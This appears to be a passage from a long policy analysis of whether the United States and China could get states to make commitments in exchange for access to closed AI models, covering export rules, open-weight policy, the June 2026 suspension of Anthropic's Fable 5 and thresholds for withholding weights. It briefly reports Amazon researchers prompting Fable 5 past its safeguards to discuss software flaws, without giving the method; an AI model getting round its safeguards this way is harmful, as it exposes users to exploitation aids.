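The United States and China could jointly ask each state for a single promise in exchange for access to both countries' models. Chinese companies could still compete on price, but a state would make the same promise whichever supplier it used, and would lose access to both countries' models if it broke that promise. Washington and Beijing would have to agree on what to ask for and on when a state had broken its promise. That would be difficult because each wants allies the other doesn't have.

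### What Washington and Beijing could agree on

A narrower agreement on dangerous models, like the joint standards that Scher and colleagues suggest, looks more realistic. The Commerce Ministry's spokesperson said China wants to talk with other countries about the spread of AI technology and the risk of losing control of it. China's proposed ban on exporting malicious-code technology suggests that the two governments worry about some of the same things.

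China and the United States could begin by testing models for a short list of dangerous capabilities before anyone publishes the weights. China would refuse an export licence to a model that failed, and the United States would need a similar power over its own developers. The two governments would need to agree only on what a model must not be able to do. Each could keep its tests secret from the other, since a shared hacking test might reveal which weaknesses a government knows about.

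A Chinese promise to hold back open models would be unusually easy to check. Inspectors might miss a secret training run, but everyone can see a public release within hours, and anyone who downloads the weights can count the parameters and test what the model can do. However, by the time anyone discovered a violation, it would be too late to retrieve a dangerous model, and Beijing could blame a leak.

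A safety agreement of this kind would do little for an access bargain. Governments could still download the models they want for tax offices, schools and hospitals, so their fallback for ordinary work would be as good as before. The agreement could even reduce demand for American help with cyberdefence, because attackers would have weaker free tools. To protect the bargain, China would have to withhold even useful models that pass every safety test, and it would want something in return, probably advanced chips.

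## What United States policy allows and promotes

The United States has no equivalent of China's draft catalogue. An American company doesn't need a federal licence to publish a model's weights, and since July 2025 the government's declared policy has been to encourage open models. Companies may also keep their weights private, so a developer could promise to withhold them, but the government would have no ready way to enforce that promise or extend it to other developers.

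### The diffusion rule and its moving line

On 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released the diffusion rule, which addressed the spread of AI chips and models. According to King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips* (2025), a law firm's guide, companies would need a licence to send abroad the weights of a closed model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Customers based in 18 allied and partner countries, such as Japan and Germany, could receive the weights without a licence if they stored them securely. BIS would apply a presumption of denial to licence applications for almost all other customers.

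The AI Diffusion Rule didn't cover published weights, however powerful the model. Its guidelines for data centres, reproduced in the AI law database AGORA under *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), add that nothing in them should "prevent intentional publication of model weights, data, or code". A company could therefore have posted a model's weights online for anyone to download, including in China, even if it would have needed a licence to send the same weights privately to a customer in India.

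BIS also exempted any closed model less powerful than the best open-weight one. This makes sense for a single export, since refusing someone a model achieves little when a better one is free. But it meant that the United States controlled fewer closed models as open ones improved. Suppose American companies have three closed models above the training threshold, worth 100, 90 and 75 to a typical state. If the best open model is worth 70, all three need a licence. An open release worth 80 exempts the weakest, and one worth 95 exempts the second as well.

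As King & Spalding describe the exemption, the best open model could come from any country, and DeepSeek could have loosened American export controls by publishing a good enough model. The government could withhold only what nobody else was giving away, so BIS had in effect written the central problem of an access bargain into law.

How fast the controls shrank would have depended on what "less powerful" meant. If BIS had compared models by performance, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro would have ended the licence requirement for Claude Fable 5 in November 2026, going by Raschka's scores. If BIS had compared them by training compute, as it did for the threshold, Kimi K3.1 Pro might not have ended the requirement for any model. Epoch's estimate for the earlier Kimi K2.5 is about a seventeenth of the threshold, and nobody knew of an open model above the threshold when BIS released the rule. If so,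 the controls would have stayed in place, but some of the models they covered would have had freely available equivalents, so a negotiator would have been no better off.

The rule also contained its own access bargain, based on chips. Most countries outside the favoured 18 could each import computing power equal to up to roughly 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips between 2025 and 2027. BIS could double this allowance if a government gave the United States certain assurances. Companies that wanted approval to build large data centres abroad had to stop relying on advanced Chinese chips and network equipment, and some could lose their approval if their government ended its arrangement with the United States. Freely available weights would have done little to weaken this part of the rule, because a country needs chips to run them.

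Nobody found out whether other governments would have accepted these terms. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced in May 2025 that it was withdrawing the rule, but did not formally rescind it until November 2026. In the rescission notice, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), BIS says that the government never enforced the rule.

### What the AI Action Plan promotes

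The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, published on 23 July 2025, calls for "leading open models founded on American values" (AGORA, *2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025). It argues that open models could become global standards in some areas of business and research, and that this gives them "geostrategic value". The United States would gain this kind of influence through widespread use of American models, whereas a negotiator relies on being able to refuse access to them.

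The plan recommends five measures:

- developing a financial market for computing power, so that startups and academics can rent it without signing long contracts
- working with technology companies to give researchers more access to computing power, models and data through the National AI Research Resource, a pilot programme
- making that programme permanent
- publishing a new national strategy for AI research
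- having NTIA bring companies and other interested groups together to help smaller businesses adopt open models

None of these pays a leading developer to publish a model, and the plan says the choice between open and closed release is "fundamentally up to the developer". The plan also doesn't ask federal agencies to use open models, as FedScoop's *Open-source AI could provide ‘geostrategic value,’ Trump AI plan says* (2025) notes. Two years earlier, Mozilla president Mark Surman had suggested that government purchasing could give open-source technology the market it lacked.

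Nathan Lambert, who had helped write one research institute's advice to the White House, welcomed the plan in Interconnects' *The White House's plan for open models & AI research*. He contrasted it with Biden's 2023 executive order, which barely addressed open models except to include those trained with more than 10^26 operations among the models that needed testing before release. But Lambert thought the United States had few open models largely because companies earned little by releasing them, and the plan does almost nothing to make releasing them more profitable. More computing power for universities might produce useful research models, but probably not one that could compete with Kimi K3.1 Pro.

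A year later, the results were modest. In October 2026, the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* described Chinese laboratories as "the global default for open-weight AI" and American open releases as voluntary one-offs that nobody could plan around. The best American open model in December, Amazon's Ergo, was almost twice as far behind the frontier as Moonshot's. The government had made more progress on the plan's related instruction for CAISI to evaluate Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points. CAISI has since tested several models, also checking their security, and the Manhattan Institute cites CAISI's finding that DeepSeek's models were far easier to jailbreak than American ones.

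The plan's wording matters to an access bargain mainly because it leaves companies free to withhold their models' weights, even though the administration would prefer that they release them.

### A safety review that leaves out open models

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are "covered frontier models", based on classified tests of their hacking ability. Developers can choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to "trusted partners", and can work with officials to select those partners. The order states that nothing in its section on these measures authorises a mandatory licence for the "development, publication, release, or distribution"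 of a model.

Officials showed companies the resulting framework on 4 August, but the White House didn't publish the text. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either term. It excludes open models, and nothing in it should be read as restricting them once their developers have released them. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) describes the exemption as covering open models from American companies.

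Exempting open models is odd if the aim is safety, since a developer can't recall them once they are released. The exemption probably does little harm while the best American open models trail the frontier by about six months, but it would matter a great deal if an American company published a model as good as the best closed ones.

Officials seem to have left themselves room to review open-weight models, which the framework currently exempts. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reports that officials told companies at the August meeting that they were considering extending the framework to these models. Xinhua, China's state news agency, drawing on American press reports, adds that exempt models might have to undergo review if their capabilities leapt ahead. Tech Brew interprets the exemption as a sign that the administration wants more American open models after the summer's argument over Chinese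 ones. Both could be true if the administration wants capable open models but is wary of them becoming too capable.

The exemption slightly favours open release in the meantime, because a company that publishes its weights doesn't have to wait for the review. If a company delays a closed model by 30 days and open developers keep their usual pace, it loses about a third of the 93-day lead that Raschka measured. In the running example, where value grows by 2 points a month, the gap shrinks by 2 points.

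A voluntary review can also come with pressure. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, asks whether the government might use early access to impose "soft mandates" or extract concessions from developers. The government has other ways to put pressure on a company that refuses, as Anthropic had learned in June when the Commerce Department cut off its foreign users. If officials extended the framework to open models, they might persuade a company not to publish one, even without the legal power to forbid it. But a foreign government would have no reason to rely on private persuasion under rules it isn't allowed to read.

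The selection of trusted partners may be the part of the order most useful to an access bargain. A provider that wants to reward states for their commitments needs a way to decide who gets a new model first, and American officials now have one. Axios reports that it's unclear whether any foreign government would qualify.

### What to do about Chinese open models

When the Action Plan came out, Interconnects wrote that an early attempt to ban models such as Qwen and DeepSeek was unlikely. A year later, after Kimi K3 came out, officials were considering the hosting liability, import restrictions and sanctions described earlier.

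Most of the purposes that restrictions like these could serve have little to do with an access bargain. A ban on American companies using Kimi K3 might protect their data and help American developers find customers, but a ministry in Nairobi could still download the model and use it as an alternative to the bargain. To support the bargain, a restriction has to make the model harder to get or less useful outside the United States.

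A ban on hosting would come closer, since many users reach Chinese models through American companies. The Manhattan Institute notes that Amazon, Microsoft and specialist firms such as Together AI offer these models, and that competition among hosts pushes prices towards the cost of the computing power. Foreign customers might pay more if American companies stopped hosting the models, but they could still use Chinese hosts.

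When BIS rescinded the diffusion rule in November 2026, it also began requiring a licence to send advanced chips to overseas data centres that will rent large amounts of computing power to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The licence requirement took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence, and BIS has threatened import restrictions and other measures against countries that tolerate evasion.

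This closes much of the gap that had let Chinese developers rent chips they couldn't import, and Congress didn't have to act. If it slows the training of the next Kimi or Qwen model, the lag grows even though nobody has agreed to withhold anything, which would be as good as restraint for a negotiator. But at 2 points a month, a 30-point concession needs a lag of fifteen months. The best open model is only about three months behind, so the rule would have to set every open developer back by about another twelve months.

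The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) will also decide licence applications case by case, so it could offer easier terms to a Chinese developer that kept its best weights private. Nothing suggests that it plans to. BIS justifies the rule by citing military and intelligence uses of advanced AI, and a closed Chinese model could serve those uses as well as an open one.

The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient is an American company, in which case the exporter must meet reporting requirements. BIS says it chose these countries because of the risk of chips being diverted. The rule also gives Washington something to offer them, since their own companies now need American permission to import the chips. The Carnegie Endowment article proposed trading data centres for security commitments with countries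 including Indonesia and Brazil.

### Paying companies to publish

The Manhattan Institute proposes making open-weight releases a condition of antitrust protection. American AI companies want Congress to protect them from antitrust liability when they cooperate against security threats, such as the theft and distillation of their models. Under the proposal, a company that claimed this protection would have to publish capable open-weight versions of its models on a predictable schedule, once each had passed an independent risk evaluation.

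The trade is clever because the companies would have to provide something they currently refuse to give. The leading laboratories don't publish even their older models, partly because they fear distillation, and the safe harbour would make it easier for them to fight it together. Users would get regular American releases, and any company with servers could sell access to them, which would keep prices low. The trade would also weaken the criticism that an antitrust exemption simply protects the market leaders.

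The proposal could be compatible with restraint, although it appears at first to rule it out. A restraint commitment sets the earliest date on which a company may publish a model, and the safe harbour would set the latest. A company could satisfy both by publishing each model exactly fifteen months after its closed release. The independent evaluation would also be a natural point at which to stop a dangerous model from being published.

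But a fifteen-month delay would defeat the proposal's purpose. The proposal aims to win back developers who now start with Qwen or DeepSeek, and they won't switch to a model that is a year behind the free Chinese one. To compete in general ability, American releases would have to trail the frontier by only two or three months. At 2 points a month, that would leave a negotiator with a gap of 4 to 6 points. The proposal could probably coexist with a ban on publishing dangerous models, but not with the long delay that an access bargain needs, unless China agreed to the same delay.

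### Three proposals in Congress

Members of Congress have proposed three broader plans to regulate frontier AI, none of which had become law by early December 2026. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), published by the AI policy publication Transformer, each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The plans differ in ways that would matter for open release.

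Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model, when the regulator could still prevent harm from open weights. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, so developers would know less in advance about what might get a model blocked. The regulator would also have to block an open model before publication for the block to work.

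The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people. If that liability applied to every downloaded copy, a developer that published weights would be responsible for thousands of copies it couldn't monitor, including ones that strangers had modified. Many companies would stop publishing their strongest models, even if no one ordered them to. If liability instead ended when someone else took over the model, developers could escape it by releasing the weights. The draft would also place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they might learn of a planned release early enough to object.

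All three plans address dangerous models. They would let the United States carry out the narrow agreement with China described earlier, under which each government stops its own companies from publishing models that fail safety tests. The government would need a different law to hold back a harmless model to keep a treaty partner from getting it free.

Any law that requires permission to publish weights would also face a constitutional challenge. The First Amendment restricts the government's power to stop people from publishing, and American courts distrust licensing more than any other form of control. In 2000 a federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley*, a case about encryption exports, that the amendment protects source code because programmers use code to exchange ideas. Weights are a harder case, since nobody can learn much from reading billions of numbers. In *A First Amendment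 Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections anyway.

A safety regulator could probably defend blocking the release of a model that helps people make biological weapons. The government would find it much harder to persuade a judge that it may suppress a useful, harmless model because the model's scarcity helps American diplomats. Companies that agree among themselves to withhold models for an access bargain risk an antitrust case, and if Congress orders them to withhold models, the law could be challenged on free-speech grounds.

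### What is forbidden and what is merely unrewarded

None of these rules or policies requires a company to publish its weights. The Manhattan Institute's proposal would require this only of companies that chose to claim the safe harbour. Gold's proposed law would go further, but it remains one writer's suggestion.

| What an American developer might do | Legal position | Government's attitude |
|---|---|---|
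| Publish a frontier model's weights | Allowed | Encouraged, and exempt from the voluntary review |
| Keep its own weights private | Allowed | Left to the company, with no reward |
| Sign a contract with the government not to publish | Probably allowed | No programme offers anything in return |
| Agree with competitors not to publish | Serious antitrust risk | The administration dismissed the companies' request for a broad exemption |

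Under American law, only a pact between competitors clearly carries legal risk. Policy discourages companies from withholding model weights more weakly, by praising open models and sparing them a review. For most companies, the larger obstacle is losing users to rivals, and the federal government doesn't compensate them for that loss.

A company that decided to withhold its weights anyway could keep doing so for years, as Anthropic has. But a foreign negotiator needs to know that the company won't change its mind, and a blog post or website policy doesn't guarantee that. A stronger commitment would be a contract in which the government offers chips, computing power or government purchases in exchange for a promise not to publish, with a penalty for breaking it that exceeds what the company could earn by publishing. This would require no new power to censor, because the company would have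 agreed to the restriction. However, the contract would bind only the companies that signed, and an American developer that refused could still publish a model that everyone could use instead.

The executive branch also can't promise much on the developers' behalf. By its own terms, the June order can't be used as a basis for mandatory licensing. The Commerce Department might try to stop a particular release under export law, as it did with Anthropic's closed models, but it would have to act before publication and would probably end up in court. Congress would have to pass a law before the United States could reliably match a Chinese offer to stop its companies' open releases.

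### Whether promotion and restraint can be one policy

The government could promote weaker open models and hold back stronger ones without contradicting itself, provided that the threshold measures danger. *Beyond the Binary* proposes a system of this kind, in which developers may share a more capable model once they have shown that they can do so safely. NTIA similarly advised the Biden administration that the government should collect evidence on the risks of open models and compare it with set thresholds to decide when to change its approach. That evidence would include the difference in capability between open and closed models, which a negotiator would also need to know.

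The two aims conflict when the threshold for open release has to protect an access bargain. The Action Plan calls for American open models to become the world's standard, so they have to be at least as good as the free Chinese ones. But states would make a large concession for access to a closed model only if every free model were far behind it. Suppose the closed model is worth 100, the best Chinese open model is worth 80, and American companies may publish only models worth 70 or less. The American open models would be too weak to attract many users, and states would still have a free model worth 80.

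A more promising rule would let American companies match the best free foreign model but not beat it. If China has already published a model worth 80, an American one worth 80 adds nothing to what a typical state can fall back on, so the United States could compete for users without shrinking the gap. By Raschka's figures, the best American open model is now nearly three months behind the best Chinese one, which leaves American developers plenty of room to improve under this rule.

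The rule would have a drawback in countries that avoid Chinese models. Some governments don't trust software from companies subject to Beijing's laws, and for them the best free model is Ergo. Their gap is about 12 points, and it would fall to about 6 if an American company published a model as good as Kimi K3.1 Pro. These governments are probably among the most willing to sign an agreement with Washington, so the United States would be weakening its offer to them in order to compete for other countries.

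Matching China's open models could also help the United States negotiate with China. The United States now has little to offer in a mutual agreement to withhold models, because the best free model would be just as good if every American company stopped publishing. If the two countries' open models were equally good, neither country could lengthen the lag alone, so each would have a reason to want the other's agreement. They would then be like Ash and Birch in the earlier example, where a conditional pledge can work.

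The government would find it hard to reverse this policy later, because it would have spent years encouraging companies to publish, and startups, universities and cloud businesses would depend on the next release. Nvidia, which Mitchell describes as a top American developer of open-weight models, already has influence in Washington. ComplexDiscovery reports that its chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared the July letter in his first post on X. The following week he met the treasury secretary, the commerce secretary and the president.

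## Whether recipients could rely on access they cannot download

The provider in an access bargain has to convince other states that it will cut off those that cheat and keep supplying those that don't. A company that hosts its own model can end a customer's access in minutes, which makes the threat of a cutoff easy to believe but the promise of continued supply hard to believe. If developers also stopped releasing comparable open-weight models, a state that lost access unfairly would have much less to fall back on.

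### What an unreliable provider costs

The earlier examples assumed that a state keeps its access as long as it keeps its commitments. Suppose instead that there is a chance q that the provider cuts it off anyway, after the state has made a concession it can't quickly take back. Suppose also that losing the model suddenly costs the state D in disruption, because its hospitals and tax offices have built their software around it. The state now signs when

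(1 − q)(F − O) − qD ≥ C

As before, suppose access is worth 100, the best free model 50 and the concession 30. If the provider is perfectly reliable, the left side is 50, well above the 30 the state gives up. If D is 50, a 10% chance of an unfair cut-off lowers the left side to 40, and a 20% chance lowers it to 30, just enough for the state to sign.

Developers therefore have to show more restraint if the provider is unreliable. With a reliable provider, the gap has to be 30 points, which is a lag of fifteen months at 2 points a month. With a 10% risk of an unfair cut-off, the gap has to be about 39 points, a lag of more than nineteen months.

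Unfair cut-offs also weaken the deterrent against cheating, because a state that may lose access even if it complies has less reason to comply. Leaving disruption aside, inspectors had to catch 60% of cheats when the gap was 50, but they have to catch 80% if a quarter of honest members lose access anyway. Disruption strengthens the deterrent, since a member whose public services depend on the model loses more by cheating. But a government that foresees this dependence will be slower to sign.

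### The June 2026 cut-off

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for general use on 9 June 2026. Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, went only to selected partners for cyberdefence. Amazon researchers then found a way to prompt Fable 5 into identifying software flaws that its safeguards should have kept it from discussing. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the Trump administration about this, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026).

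At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. According to Khawam, the letter required the company to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model, inside or outside the United States. The order took effect immediately and covered Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationalities in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone but kept its older models available.

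In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. It argued that the flaw was narrow, and that recalling models over flaws like this would stop every developer from releasing anything new. Anthropic later tested other models on the same tasks and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several less capable ones, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. The company had an obvious interest in that result, but if it's right, the order denied foreigners something they could already get from a Chinese model.

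Access returned in stages, starting with American organizations. On 26 June Lutnick allowed listed American companies and agencies, including their foreign employees, to use Mythos 5 again. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. When the controls ended, Anthropic was still working with officials to restore Mythos 5 to its international partners.

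Anthropic added a filter that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, but also blocks more harmless coding requests. The company promised the US government earlier access to new models, computing power for official research and faster warnings about jailbreaks. Foreign customers regained access to a slightly more restrictive product, with no assurance of continued access. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a "fragile truce".

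Customers lost nineteen days of access, about 5% of a year, which wasn't a disaster because they could use older models in the meantime. But on 12 June nobody outside Washington knew whether the order would last a week or a year, and a hospital has to plan for the longer outage.

### How other countries reacted

The British member of parliament Al Carns complained that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost Fable 5. Former French prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls such infrastructure can unplug it. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted the EU to pool computing power with countries such as Canada, Australia and Singapore. Nolan (2026) collected these responses in *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* within four days of the order. The European Commission responded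 more mildly, saying that such measures "should not be discriminatory against partners" (Euronews, 2026).

The cut-off revived the same debate in India (Whitford, Patel and Newman, 2026, *US embargo reignites global sovereign AI push after Anthropic models shut down*). Allied governments seem to have had little influence on what happened next. European leaders met President Trump and Amodei at the G7 summit the following week, but according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, they did not discuss the order.

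Competitors saw a chance to win customers. The Japanese company Sakana advertised its Fugu Ultra model as free of export-control risk, and the American defence contractor Palantir urged customers abroad to use open-weight models so they could "control their fate". In *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) take these as signs of a loss of trust that will be hard to repair.

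It is harder to show that governments changed course. A group of British companies, including BAE Systems, announced plans for a "fully sovereign" frontier model. But the EU had published its plan to triple data centre capacity on 3 June, nine days before the order. Chinese open-weight models had also been gaining users since late 2024. The order probably strengthened trends that had already started.

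Those trends could still matter over several years. William Reinsch, a former head of American export controls, recalls in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* that strict controls on satellites, encryption and night-vision equipment led buyers to switch suppliers and other countries to develop substitutes, which were better than nothing even when inferior. Each unfair cut-off therefore makes the offer less valuable immediately and the fallback more valuable later.

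### Who decides who gets new models

OpenAI was also affected. On 26 June it limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request. It objected that such a process should not become "the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). The government approved a general launch in July. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that OpenAI's cooperation was voluntary in name only, since it had just seen what happened to Anthropic.

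In mid-July the administration reportedly went further and began choosing which organisations could use Anthropic's and OpenAI's most powerful models early, a choice the companies had previously made themselves. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) attributes this to two people who spoke to CNBC. One person said that approvals would run through Gold Eagle, a new clearinghouse in which officials and companies jointly find and fix software flaws. A White House official denied that the government was making the choice, saying that decisions about the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies".

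The report relies on anonymous sources, but the denial is hard to reconcile with what happened in June. Conner (2026) asks in *The Many Open Questions* whether the administration's unpublished framework for reviewing frontier models prevents companies from sharing them with foreign governments at all. An American company that promised a foreign ministry early access to its next model might not know whether it was allowed to keep that promise.

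A company can't promise more than its government permits. European agencies had only just received access to Mythos, and nothing they had agreed with Anthropic could protect that access. *Sovereign by necessity* notes that businesses and government users in allied countries had no contractual remedy either.

The order's weak legal basis didn't help them. Export controls normally apply when something crosses a border, and Reddie points out that the weights of a hosted model stay on American servers. The law is unsettled on whether letting a foreigner use the model counts as an export. Anthropic still obeyed the order the same evening. Even if a court had eventually ruled for the company, its customers would have gone without the model until then.

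A state therefore needs a promise from the provider's government as well as from the company. The state could rely on that promise more if the government published its grounds for cutting off access. RUSI contrasts the classified threshold in Trump's June order with the EU's AI Act, which sets out publicly when officials may demand access to a model. A treaty could list the permitted reasons for cutting off access. But it would probably include an exception for national security, and the provider's government would want to decide when that exception applied.

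### Ways to bind the provider

A good guarantee would let the provider cut off a member that cheats but not an honest one. Five mechanisms might help, but each has weaknesses.

| Device | Who could still break it | Could weights leak? |
|---|---|---|
| Long supply contract | The provider's government | No new risk |
| Several suppliers | A government that controls all of them, or several governments together | No new risk |
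| Hosting in the recipient's country | Whoever holds the keys to the model | Yes, from every site |
| Weights in escrow | The provider's government, the escrow agent or the agent's host country | Yes, especially after release |
| International reserve | Supplier governments or the host country | Yes, from the reserve's data centres |

A long supply contract can fix the price and the service for years, but courts often excuse a company from performing when its government makes performance illegal. Microsoft has promised European customers that it would go to court if any government ordered it to suspend services in Europe. Going to court is useful against an order that lasts for years, but it would do almost nothing for customers if the order lasted only nineteen days.

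A contract could require ninety days' notice, which would give a ministry time to move its software to another model. But the provider would want an exception for emergencies, and Washington treated the Amazon finding as an emergency, so the ministry might still get no notice. The provider could also deposit money abroad, to be paid to the customer after any unfair cut-off, whoever ordered it. An American official would find it harder to stop that payment than to stop the service.

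A state with several suppliers is less likely to lose all access. If two suppliers each have a 10% chance of cutting it off, and the risks are independent, the chance of losing both is 1%. Two American suppliers don't offer that protection, because the US government can restrict both, as it did with Anthropic and OpenAI within two weeks of each other. The state would need suppliers in different countries, but the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power behind frontier AI. A second supplier could also let a state that violates the bargain keep its access, unless both suppliers' governments agree to punish the same violations.

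**Hosting in the recipient's country.** *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* considers giving a model's weights to licensed organisations in member states, which would adapt the model and sell access to it locally. The provider can still switch the model off from abroad if the weights are encrypted and it has to renew the key every month. If the recipient holds the key, nobody else can switch the model off, even when the recipient cheats.

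Every site is also a target for thieves. If each of fifty sites independently had a 2% chance a year of having its weights stolen, the chance of at least one theft would be 64% a year. If the thief published the weights, this would undo the restraint that the bargain relied on. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that the tamper-proof chips Gomes favours could eventually reduce this risk.

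**Weights in escrow.** Software companies sometimes leave their source code with a neutral agent, who gives it to the customer if the company goes bankrupt. An AI developer could likewise deposit its weights with an agent, who would release them to recipients if the developer unfairly cut off their access. The same paper on hardware guarantees considers chips that refuse to run a new model until the developer has shared it with agreed parties, and concludes that this would be hard without a trusted third party like an escrow agent.

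The deposit of model weights would have to be held outside the provider's country, or that country's government could seize it. But sending weights abroad is an export, so the government could forbid the next deposit and leave the agent holding an ageing model. Someone would also have to decide quickly whether a cut-off was unfair, because the deposit would lose value during a long dispute.

A state that would rather own the weights than rent access might try to provoke an unfair cut-off, because escrow would then give it the weights. The escrow agent could avoid this by temporarily running the model for the state and never handing over the weights.

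An agent that runs models for many states resembles an international reserve. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has one for nuclear fuel, a bank of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan. A country that can't buy fuel on the market because of a political dispute can buy it from the bank if it accepts the agency's inspections. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites the fuel bank as a precedent for an international body that provides access to AI.

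The fuel bank supplies reactor fuel without giving anyone the ability to enrich uranium. An AI reserve could likewise supply answers from a model without releasing its weights. But stored models would become outdated, unlike stored uranium, so suppliers would have to keep depositing new ones. The reserve would also need enough chips to serve a whole country at short notice. The US government could weaken the reserve by withholding new models or chips.

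The reserve would also need rules for refusing service to members that cheat. In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes proposes sending serious or repeated violations to a multilateral body, with penalties that could include losing access to shared computing power. A similar body could decide whether a provider's cut-off was justified, and the reserve would serve only members it had cleared.

### How reliable the supply would have to be

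A state might sign a bargain and still wish that developers had kept publishing. In the original example, signing leaves it with 70, compared with 80 when it had the free model. Even a perfect guarantee of supply wouldn't make up the difference. To be as well off as before, the state would have to gain at least 10 from something else, such as the safety that other members' commitments bring.

Suppose those commitments are worth 20 to the state, leaving it with 90, or 10 more than before. If it were unfairly cut off, it would lose 50 in value and another 50 through disruption. The loss in value is that large because the best free model is now worth only 50. The state would therefore accept the new arrangement only if the chance of an unfair cut-off was 10% or less.

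That is the chance over the whole life of the agreement, so for a ten-year agreement it allows a risk of only about 1% a year. A government would find it hard to believe the risk is that low with a provider whose own government cut off every foreign user in 2026. Even a 3% annual risk adds up to 26% over ten years.

Limiting the damage from a cut-off looks more promising than asking for a firmer commitment. If ninety days' notice removed the disruption, the loss from a cut-off would be 50, and the state could accept a 20% risk of one. If a reserve also kept a recent model running and reduced the loss to 20, the state could accept a 50% risk. The reserve would have to be outside the provider's control and working before developers stopped releasing open-weight models, because those models protect the state now.

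The provider might refuse to be bound this tightly. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a paper on how the United States could credibly promise to respect other countries' sovereignty, warns that commitments about its use of powerful AI might help adversaries coerce the United States. American officials would also have to let an outside body judge their reasons for cutting off a state, and in June they didn't give those reasons in detail even to Anthropic. If the United States won't accept such review, a cautious government has good reason to oppose restraint on open-weight releases, even if it would sign the bargain once the free models were gone.

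## What a commitment would say: thresholds, delays and exceptions

A government that distrusts conditional access might still accept restraint on open-weight releases if it covered few models or ended on a known date. A commitment has to specify which models developers may not publish, for how long, and with what exceptions.

### Two purposes, two lines

A rule to prevent misuse and a rule to protect an access bargain would withhold different models. In the original example, the bargain fails if anyone publishes a model worth more than 70. Suppose developers have four new models ready:

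| Model | Value to a typical state | Dangerous? | Misuse rule | Bargaining rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General assistant, poor at hacking | 80 | No | Publish | Withhold |
| General assistant, expert at hacking | 85 | Yes | Withhold | Withhold |
| Virus-design tool | 10 | Yes | Withhold | Publish |
| Small translation model | 20 | No | Publish | Publish |

The harmless assistant causes most of the difficulty, because only the negotiator has a reason to withhold it. The virus-design tool is the opposite case, since few ministries would want it, and a rule based on general ability would not cover it. *Beyond the Binary* compares two reports on AI and biological weapons, one by the US National Academies on specialised design tools and one by RAND mainly on general models. The reports differ widely on how urgent the danger is, partly because they cover different kinds of model.

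Drafters have four main ways to limit open-weight releases: by training compute, dangerous-capability tests, distance from the frontier or a fixed delay. Each would have led to a different result for Moonshot's Kimi K3.

### Training compute

Computing power is the easiest quantity to write into a rule. A developer can estimate how much a training run will use before starting it, so it knows in advance whether it may publish the resulting model. The withdrawn American diffusion rule and China's draft catalogue both set a threshold of 10^26 operations.

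A limit of 10^26 training operations would probably have allowed K3's release. *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* reports that K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Epoch estimates that the earlier Kimi K2.5, which has about one trillion, took about 5.8 × 10^24 operations to train. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters a model uses for each piece of text, multiplied by the amount of text. If Moonshot scaled up both by a factor of 2.8, K3 took about 4.5 × 10^25 operations, which is less than half of 10^26 but well above the 10^25 at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk.

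A threshold at 10^26 would miss most of the best closed models too. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed in December that most Claude models released in 2026 used less compute than that, and many used far less, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心.

Lowering the compute threshold helps only for a while, because developers need less compute each year to reach the same ability. They can also improve a model without a larger pretraining run. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that governments were writing laws on the assumption that larger pretraining runs produce better models, just as companies turned to methods such as letting a model reason for longer before it answers.

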